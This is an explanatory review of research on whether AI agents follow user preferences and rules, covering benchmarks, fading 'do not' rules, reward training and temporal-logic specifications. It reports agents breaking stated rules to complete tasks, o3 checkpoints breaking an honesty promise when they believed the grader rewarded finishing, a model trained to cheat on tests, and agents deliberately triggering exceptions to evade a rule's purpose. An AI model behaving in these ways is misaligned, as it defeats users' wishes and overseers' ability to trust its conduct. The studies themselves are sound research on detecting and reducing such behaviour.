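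The policy is the language model. It takes in the text of the conversation so far, including the results of earlier actions, and outputs the next action, such as a click, a database query or a message to the user. Since the input contains the history, the agent needs no automaton to track whether it has already asked for permission, but it does have to use that history.

Developers first train the model to predict text and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work. The grader may be another language model or a program that runs tests on the model's code. This training happens before the user states the preference. If it taught the model to follow instructions in general, the agent can respect a preference that no reward covered, whereas the ladder robot could take a preference into account only through its reward.

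Testers check compliance by examining a log of the agent's actions. In ST-WebAgentBench, a browser benchmark by Levy and colleagues, the rules appear in every observation the agent receives, in a fixed order of priority: the organisation's rules, the user's preferences, then the task instructions. If a user asks for a public code repository but the company wants new repositories kept private, the agent must make the repository private to comply.

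### Preferences the agent has to find out

Users often don't state all their preferences at the start. *ACCORD*, the shopping and travel benchmark, includes four kinds of preference that come up during a task. A language model plays the user and follows rules about when to reveal each one:

- A *hidden* preference is fixed, but the user mentions it only when asked. A shoe size is an example.
- A *flexible* preference still earns partial credit if the agent doesn't meet it.
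- An *unachievable* preference can't be met, for example because a colour is out of stock. The user accepts a fallback, but reveals it only after the agent reports the problem.
- A *triggered* preference forms when the agent mentions something the user hadn't thought of, such as running shoes with carbon-fibre plates.

The table shows how well five models met each kind with a standard prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. It covers only runs in which the agent bought or booked something.

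| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because agents still get points when they miss one. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, but in travel, finding an acceptable fallback was about as hard. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 93% of the shopping tasks and all the travel tasks, but it met every preference in only 26% of shopping runs and 21% of travel runs. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

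These agents mostly failed to learn what the user wanted, which is different from ignoring a stated preference. In shopping, they sent the user few messages, and one model's median was zero. When Claude was prompted to consider asking a question before each step, its share of perfect runs rose to 29% in shopping but fell to 19% in travel.

The preferences in this benchmark concern what the agent buys or books, but preferences about how it does a task can be triggered in the same way. For example, the ladder user may think of the storage area only when the robot mentions planning to walk through it.

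### Do "do not" rules fade?

An agent can also stop following a rule that the user stated clearly at the start. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. The agent helped to debug a web application and, on the second turn, read a file with eight rules about the format of its answers: three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

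The best-known result comes from one model and one rule. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, while it included the required incident number every time. The full results are less tidy. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for four models, and the table shows the percentages at turn 5 and turn 25, with 30 trials for most entries:

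| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do start with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Do give the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Do end with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| Don't use bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| Don't use code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
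| Don't use headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Don't use the first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Don't use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The models kept following most of the "don't" rules. Compliance dropped sharply only for the rules against bullet points, in two models, and code blocks, in one. At turn 5, Nemotron broke the "do" rules more often than the "don't" rules. These results may be better described as declining compliance with rules that forbid what a model would otherwise do by default, such as using bullet points in an incident report.

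Gamage attributes the fading mainly to attention. As the conversation grows, the file with the rules becomes a smaller and more distant part of the input. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out another explanation. Each time the agent writes "STATUS:", it adds an example of the correct behaviour to its input. Leaving out bullet points adds no visible example, and using them once adds an example of the wrong behaviour.

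Other material in the input can have the same effect much sooner. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens (word pieces), compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Length alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because in tests of two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length accounted for 38% of the increase in rule-breaking for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it for Llama 3.3 70B.

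Gamage reports that repeating the formatting rules restores compliance, and recommends repeating them at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Nobody has shown that models stop following "never reveal a password" as quickly as they stop following a rule about bullet points. The rates could differ because developers train models to protect passwords, whereas Gamage's formatting rules were arbitrary.

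### Finishing the task within the rules

In 2024, three agents built on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks in ST-WebAgentBench, and 15.0% without breaking any rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more, although the number of rules made little difference to the overall completion rate. The violation-free rate would fall this way if each rule added its own chance of a violation. For example, an agent with a 95% chance of obeying each of ten rules, independently of the others, would obey all ten about 60% of the time.

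The newest scores come from *SkillHarness*, in which Chen and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini on two of the benchmark's applications, the code-hosting site GitLab and the customer database SuiteCRM. They also gave the agent written skills, reusable instructions that a system had extracted from earlier runs. Each cell shows the completion rate, then the rate under policy.

| Agent | GitLab | SuiteCRM | Overall |
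|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 17.4%, 17.4% | 20.5%, 5.1% | 17.5%, 14.2% |
| Skills from successful runs only | 17.4%, 16.7% | 26.9%, 19.3% | 21.3%, 17.5% |
| Skills from successes, failures and violations | 43.1%, 36.5% | 36.1%, 26.9% | 38.9%, 31.3% |

(The overall figures don't match any fixed weighting of the two applications, so they are best treated as approximate.)

The best set of skills more than doubled both overall rates, but about a fifth of completed tasks still involved a violation, the same share as without skills. That share fell from about 75% to 25% on SuiteCRM but rose from 0% to 15% on GitLab.

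Chen and colleagues also read the skills to check whether they broke the benchmark's rules. They found violations in 12 of the 16 skills that one method had learned from successful runs alone, compared with one of the 46 skills that also drew on failures and violations. A method that keeps whatever led to success also keeps any forbidden steps involved, much as an agent trained on reward alone does.

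These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024, which covered a third application and counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 systems, including stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks with simulated customer records. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents avoided the forbidden actions in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%.

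On tasks with prohibitions, agents took a forbidden action in 8.8% of trials and failed in some other way in 24.4%. On tasks without prohibitions, they succeeded in 82.1% of trials, a rate about 15 points higher. Violations were too few to account for the whole difference. Either the prohibitions made it harder to find a permitted way to finish, or the tasks that had them were harder to begin with.

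Older agents showed a more extreme version of this pattern. In *HarmonyGuard*, which also used ST-WebAgentBench, Chen and colleagues measured compliance rates of 88% to 96% for three types of rule, but completion under policy was only 3% to 7%. Adding a second agent that checked each reasoning step and suggested corrections raised compliance to between 92% and 99%, and completion under policy by one or two points.

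### Is reward training to blame?

Reinforcement learning could weaken compliance if the grader rewards finished tasks regardless of how the agent completes them. Comparing models is one way to look for this effect. In Gamage's experiment, without the extra tool descriptions, the share of turn-25 reports that broke at least one rule ranged from 0% for Gemma 4 to 100% for GPT-4o-mini.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The two models come from different companies, so they probably also differ in size, training text, safety training and what their graders rewarded. Even if the model with more reinforcement learning broke more rules, any of these differences could be the reason.

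*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a test with 690 office tasks. GPT-4 completed 43% of them in 2024 and caused unintended harm, such as sending an email to the wrong person, in 26%. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and caused harm in 1.9%. Most of its few failures were harmful. The models that completed the most tasks also caused the least harm, so the trend over time does not suggest that more training generally makes agents more careless. But sending an email to the wrong person is usually a mistake, and an agent can make fewer mistakes without becoming more willing to follow a rule that makes its task harder.

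A closer test compares *checkpoints*, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed its grader would reward. These usually coincide, so the experiment had to separate them:

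1. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A model that ignores its grader should not break it more often just because the grader rewards finishing the task.

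| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may respond as if it were being tested. They also ran 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference over the user's or developer's, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on the documents.

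The results show that the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, not that training made the model break more promises. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time, and the early one well over 40% of the time. When they believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two. A model may therefore respect a user's preference only as long as it expects a grader to reward it for doing so.

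Checkpoints of one run share a starting model and training method, so comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of reward training than comparing different companies' models does. But this was a single run, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

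Compliance can also fail when no reward is involved. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to imitate two teachers, one that followed safety rules and one that ignored them, on customer-database tasks adapted from ST-WebAgentBench. The model imitated both about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it imitated the safe teacher considerably less well. The same happened with a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid risky regions.

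Their explanation is that safe behavior depends on the task in a more complicated way than behavior that ignores safety. If the ladder robot's target moves by one cell, the shortest route usually changes by about a step, but the shortest permitted route may switch to the other side of the room if the storage area is in the way. Slutzky and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple class of control problems, where in many cases a small change in the task can require a larger change in the best controller if the controller must also withstand disturbances. More reward training on a limited set of tasks might therefore leave the same gap.

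### Putting the constraints into the reward

Graders that ignore users' preferences may be part of the problem. Two methods make the grader check whether written answers and plans follow those preferences.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, started from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid plan and added a second reward for paying attention to the constraints. The training program gives the model each request twice, once in full and once with the constraints removed, and compares the probabilities of its answers:

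reward = task reward + α × KL(answers with constraints ‖ answers without constraints)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0 if the constraints don't change the model's probabilities. Suppose a user doesn't want to drive, and the model has to choose between a train and a car. If its probability of picking the train is 0.9 with the constraint and 0.5 without it, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

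The divergence would also be 0.37 if the constraint made the model pick the *car* with probability 0.9. The second reward therefore measures whether the constraint affects the answer, not whether the answer satisfies it. The task reward has to steer the model toward answers that satisfy the constraint. The task reward also carries far more weight, because α is only 0.001.

Qi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B and tested it on travel plans with constraints such as a budget, and on instructions for stacking blocks:

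| Share of plans that pass | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, all constraints | 2.2% | 45.0% | 56.1% |
| Travel, the user's constraints only | 27.8% | 48.9% | 59.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 31.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that reward training weakens compliance in general. The second reward added 20 passing plans out of 180 in the travel test and 17 out of 500 in the block-stacking test. Removing the constraints in particular seems to matter, because when the program removed the goal instead, the block-stacking score was 70.4%, lower than with no second reward.

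Qi and colleagues found no loss in task success. The share of travel plans that met common-sense requirements rose from 74.4% to 81.7%, and scores on a test of planning with software tools rose slightly. The method needs extra computation because the model must process each request a second time. It can also fail badly if the designer measures the difference another way. When squared differences replaced the divergence, training collapsed and the score for stacking blocks fell to 0.2%.

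In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) checked each constraint separately, using a program for constraints such as length and format and a language model for matters such as style. The simplest reward is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, but a weak model rarely gets a 1. A reward equal to the share of constraints met is easier to earn but less informative, because two responses that break different constraints can receive the same reward.

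Their method, HiR, keeps the all-or-nothing reward and adapts the idea of hindsight experience replay. If a response meets three of five constraints, the program deletes the other two from the instruction and adds the shortened instruction to the training data, with the same response as a success. The original attempt still counts as a failure. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint on four tests:

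| Test | Before training | Reward for meeting all constraints | Reward for the share met | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.6% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| IFBench | 26.2% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| MulDimIF | 51.4% | 72.2% | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| FollowBench | 61.5% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 65.1% |

All three rewards improved compliance on every test. The largest gain, on MulDimIF, may overstate the general effect because some of the training data came from the same source. The same language model judged responses in both training and testing, so part of the gain on things like style may be specific to that model's judgments.

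To check whether the training harmed other abilities, Zhang and colleagues tested three models on mathematics, science and general knowledge before and after it. Of the nine scores, five rose, one stayed the same and three fell, with changes between −2.4 and +2.8 points. Neither this method nor CARL was tested on agents that act over many turns in a browser or a database, where an agent can gradually stop following a rule and a forbidden step can be the quickest way to finish.

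## Can an agent satisfy the formula and still defeat the preference?

Yes, an agent can satisfy the formula and still defeat the preference by avoiding the situation the formula covers, or by bringing about an exception that switches it off. The formula may also mean something different from what the user thinks. In experiments, even people trained in logic often misread formulas or wrote the wrong ones.

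### Rules that never apply

Suppose the user allows the robot into the storage area but wants it to warn anyone inside. One way to write "whenever you enter storage, sound the horn" is

G (`storage` → `horn`)

A robot that never enters storage satisfies this formula, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*.

Staying out of storage does no harm if the user only wants to avoid startling people. But if the user expected the robot to check the shelves there, a perfect compliance score doesn't show that it never went in. The score would also be perfect if the horn were broken, or if the classifier for `storage` never recognised the area.

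In formal verification, a program determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. The standard test for vacuity is to replace one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then check again. Replacing `horn` with "false" gives G (`storage` → false), which means the same as G ¬`storage`. If the robot satisfies this stricter formula too, the horn made no difference, and the program reports a vacuous pass. Otherwise, the program can output a run in which the robot enters storage and sounds the horn, as the user intended.

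The program can also replace `storage` with "true", which gives G `horn`. A robot that sounds its horn all the time satisfies this version, so the test detects that kind of empty compliance.

A tester working only from recorded runs can count how often the rule applied. If a robot entered storage in three of 1,000 runs, only those three are evidence of whether it obeys the horn rule.

The user could add F `storage` to the formula to force a visit, but the robot would then have to go in even when it had no reason to. A vacuous pass is therefore a reason to ask the user what they meant.

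### Switching the rule off

Now suppose the user bans the robot from storage unless its battery is low, because there is a charger inside:

G (`storage` → `low_battery`)

With the rewards from the ladder study, the storage route earns about 2 more than the planks route, and each step reduces the total only slightly. Without discounting, the robot can therefore wait up to 450 steps for its battery to run low and still earn more than it would on the planks route. It can then fetch the broken ladder without violating the formula. The vacuity test doesn't detect this, because the robot does enter storage and the exception does make a difference.

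Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term *norm avoidance* for when an agent formally follows a rule but gets around its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. In one of the thesis's examples, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Similarly, during the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs so that they would be allowed outside.

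Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. In norm avoidance, however, the agent completes the task the designer wanted, but in a way the designer did not expect.

### When is an exception legitimate?

In Alcaraz's definition, a step is norm-avoidant if the agent does what a rule forbids while an exception applies, unless it has an acceptable excuse. There are two:

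1. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal that complies with the rule.
2. The agent triggered the exception on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have avoided triggering it.

(The definition as written requires both conditions, but Alcaraz's test cases accept either.)

The proposed remedy gives the agent several tables of Q-values and ranks actions by them in lexicographic order. Avoiding outright violations comes first. Next, the agent avoids doing forbidden things under an exception for which it is responsible. It counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. There are three versions:

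- *Lex* then maximises reward.
- *Lex-C* first tries to reach as many goals as possible, then to comply with rules even when an exception applies, and only then maximises reward.
- *Lex-O* works like Lex-C, but excuses the agent if the action that triggered the exception was also the best way to reach some goal while fully complying with the rules.

Alcaraz compared these with an agent that only maximises reward:

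| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no other route. | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but there is a longer route. | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it used less shared energy than it needed. It could use less on purpose. | use the normal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
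| The same, but it uses less because it gives energy to its neighbours. | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed. | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but serving the extra passengers is also a goal. | wait, obey the speed limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O's perfect score is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Alcaraz built the six tiny, deterministic environments from the definition, so the score mainly shows that Lex-O implements the definition correctly.

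Buying energy is wrong in one household case and right in the other, because the designer lists helping neighbours as a goal only in the second. A household agent that shared energy just to unlock the purchase would look the same as one that shared it to help neighbours. Alcaraz accepts that some readers may disagree with the verdict on this case, and suggests Lex-C for them.

Whether triggering an exception defeats the preference seems to depend on the agent's motive. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with walking a dog during lockdown if the owner would have adopted it anyway. A tester could apply the same standard to an agent by removing the exception, retraining the agent and checking whether it still does what used to trigger the exception. The ladder robot would stop standing around, whereas a household with a real goal of helping its neighbours would keep sharing. This test would be harder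 to apply to two agents that trigger exceptions for each other, a problem that Alcaraz leaves open.

The user could also close the battery loophole by banning the robot from picking anything up in storage, but they would have to notice the loophole first.

### Can people read the formulas?

Many researchers recommend temporal logic partly because they believe people can understand it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

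Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 pairings of a capture-the-flag map and a formula in signal temporal logic that restricted one team's moves. For each pairing, they had to decide whether every run allowed by the formula would win, some allowed run would lose, or no run could satisfy the formula.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three answers. They preferred formulas translated into English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between English, decision trees and raw formulas. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

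Participants also tended to approve formulas, so they usually judged valid ones correctly but mistakenly approved most of those that allowed a loss. A user checking a preference is therefore likely to approve a rule with a loophole.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024, *STL*) ran a follow-up with 55 people to test whether drawing example runs would help them judge if a formula was valid. Two groups had to draw three winning runs before they could call a formula valid, or one losing run before they could call it invalid. They scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for a group that drew nothing and the 50% expected from guessing. The differences between the groups were not significant, although the drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task.

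When a formula was invalid, the participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to produce examples, but had not found one in which the robot satisfied the formula and still lost. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

Writing formulas is harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% to 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

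The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, G. Without it, the horn rule becomes `storage` → `horn`, which applies only to the first step. A robot that starts outside storage then satisfies the rule vacuously, even if it later enters without sounding the horn.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later tested five groups. The first three answered questions about the version for finite runs, and the last two about ordinary LTL. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

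| Group | Does this run satisfy the formula? | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of automated planning, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of automated planning, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Mostly researchers at a symposium on the logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

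The groups did not all get the same questions, so small differences between them mean little. But every group found it easiest to judge a single run and hardest to write a formula.

People also have trouble with logical statements about ordinary programs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 participants judged conditions that a function's result should meet, and did so poorly and with too much confidence.

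### Asking about runs instead

A user doesn't need to know any logic to decide whether a run is acceptable. Several tools therefore generate runs that show what a formula means. For example, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which produces examples for a formula for the user to compare with what they had in mind. The researchers found STL Debugger useful for correcting their own formulas, even though they had backgrounds in logic.

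Runs on which two possible formulas disagree are the most informative. For example, G (`storage` → `horn`) requires the robot to sound the horn at every step inside storage, but "whenever you enter" may mean only the step on which it goes in. If the user is shown a run in which the robot sounds the horn once at the door and then stays inside for four steps, they can choose between the two readings just by saying whether that run is acceptable.

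Roy and Huang (2026) automate this process in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two, generates a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user about it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula.

In one example, the user wanted a robot to deliver each object before picking up the next. One candidate formula required only that a delivery follow every pickup. The program showed the user a run with two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejected the run, which eliminated that formula.

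When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found the intended formula in all 36 test cases, asking fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. However, the user was simulated and always answered correctly, and the method can find the intended formula only if it is within the size limit.

Some evidence suggests that real users can do this too. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a similar tool called PICK, which can start from formulas suggested by a language model. In their experiments, PICK worked significantly better than showing users the candidate formulas, and it helped users notice when none of the candidates was right. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report that people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements per task, starting from three to nine candidates.

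These tools show only how the candidates differ. If every candidate allows the robot into storage with a low battery, the user may never see a run in which the robot drains its battery on purpose. An agent trained on the formula might well find that loophole, so the user should also see runs from the trained agent.

### Policies between the agent's and the user's

Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, in *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, present a method that shows users how a preference would change an agent's behaviour. The method takes a trained policy and one or more formulas from the user, and doesn't require the original reward. It produces several *counterfactual policies*, which show what the agent might have done if it had also taken the formulas into account.

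The new agent receives a reward of 1 when it takes the action the original policy would have taken and −5 otherwise. The method converts each formula into a reward machine that gives 1 for fulfilling a wish or −1 for breaking a ban. It keeps these rewards separate and searches for undominated policies, so the user doesn't have to choose weights in advance. It can also list the steps where each new policy acts differently from the original.

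In one test, the original agent took the shortest path along the edge of a cliff. The user wanted it to collect a treasure and stay at least one cell away from the cliff. The method returned four policies: the original, one for each wish and one for both. On another map, the treasure was next to a cliff, so no route could satisfy both wishes. The method returned only three policies for that map, so a user could see that the wishes conflicted there.

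In another test, a waiter served two tables, waited until both were dirty and then cleared them. The user asked that the two tables never be dirty at the same time. Under the new policy, the waiter cleared the first table before serving the second and finished two steps earlier. The formula alone would also allow the waiter to serve nobody, because unused tables never get dirty. The reward for following the original policy helps prevent this.

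The method could also expose a vacuous rule. If the original robot never enters storage, the horn formula changes nothing, so the method returns only the original policy.

The tests used small grids without randomness. The method accepts only formulas for which part of a run can prove success or failure, so a rule such as "whenever you enter storage, eventually leave" needs a deadline. The penalty for breaking a ban applies only once, although a user may want the agent to keep trying after a mistake. Lequen and colleagues did not test whether the alternative policies help people find errors in their formulas.

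### Is a formula easier to understand than a reward?

Lequen and colleagues describe LTL for finite runs as more readable than reward functions and expect it to make preferences less error-prone. None of the experiments above tested this, because none compared formulas with rewards. Rewards may well be harder to read, since a reader has to work out the best policy to predict whether a robot will enter storage. The formula G ¬`storage` directly defines which runs are acceptable.

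The evidence contradicts the claim that people can reliably check a preference by reading its formula. The capture-the-flag task was difficult because participants had to consider every possible run, and a user looking for loopholes has to do the same. A good interface may make simpler tasks manageable. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to write queries about an agent's behaviour and understand the results, although some ignored the constraints in a query.

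A better argument for logic is that programs can analyse it. Given a formula, a program can generate a run that violates it, find a run that distinguishes it from another formula, or test whether an agent satisfies it vacuously. With only a reward function, someone would first have to define which runs count as acceptable.
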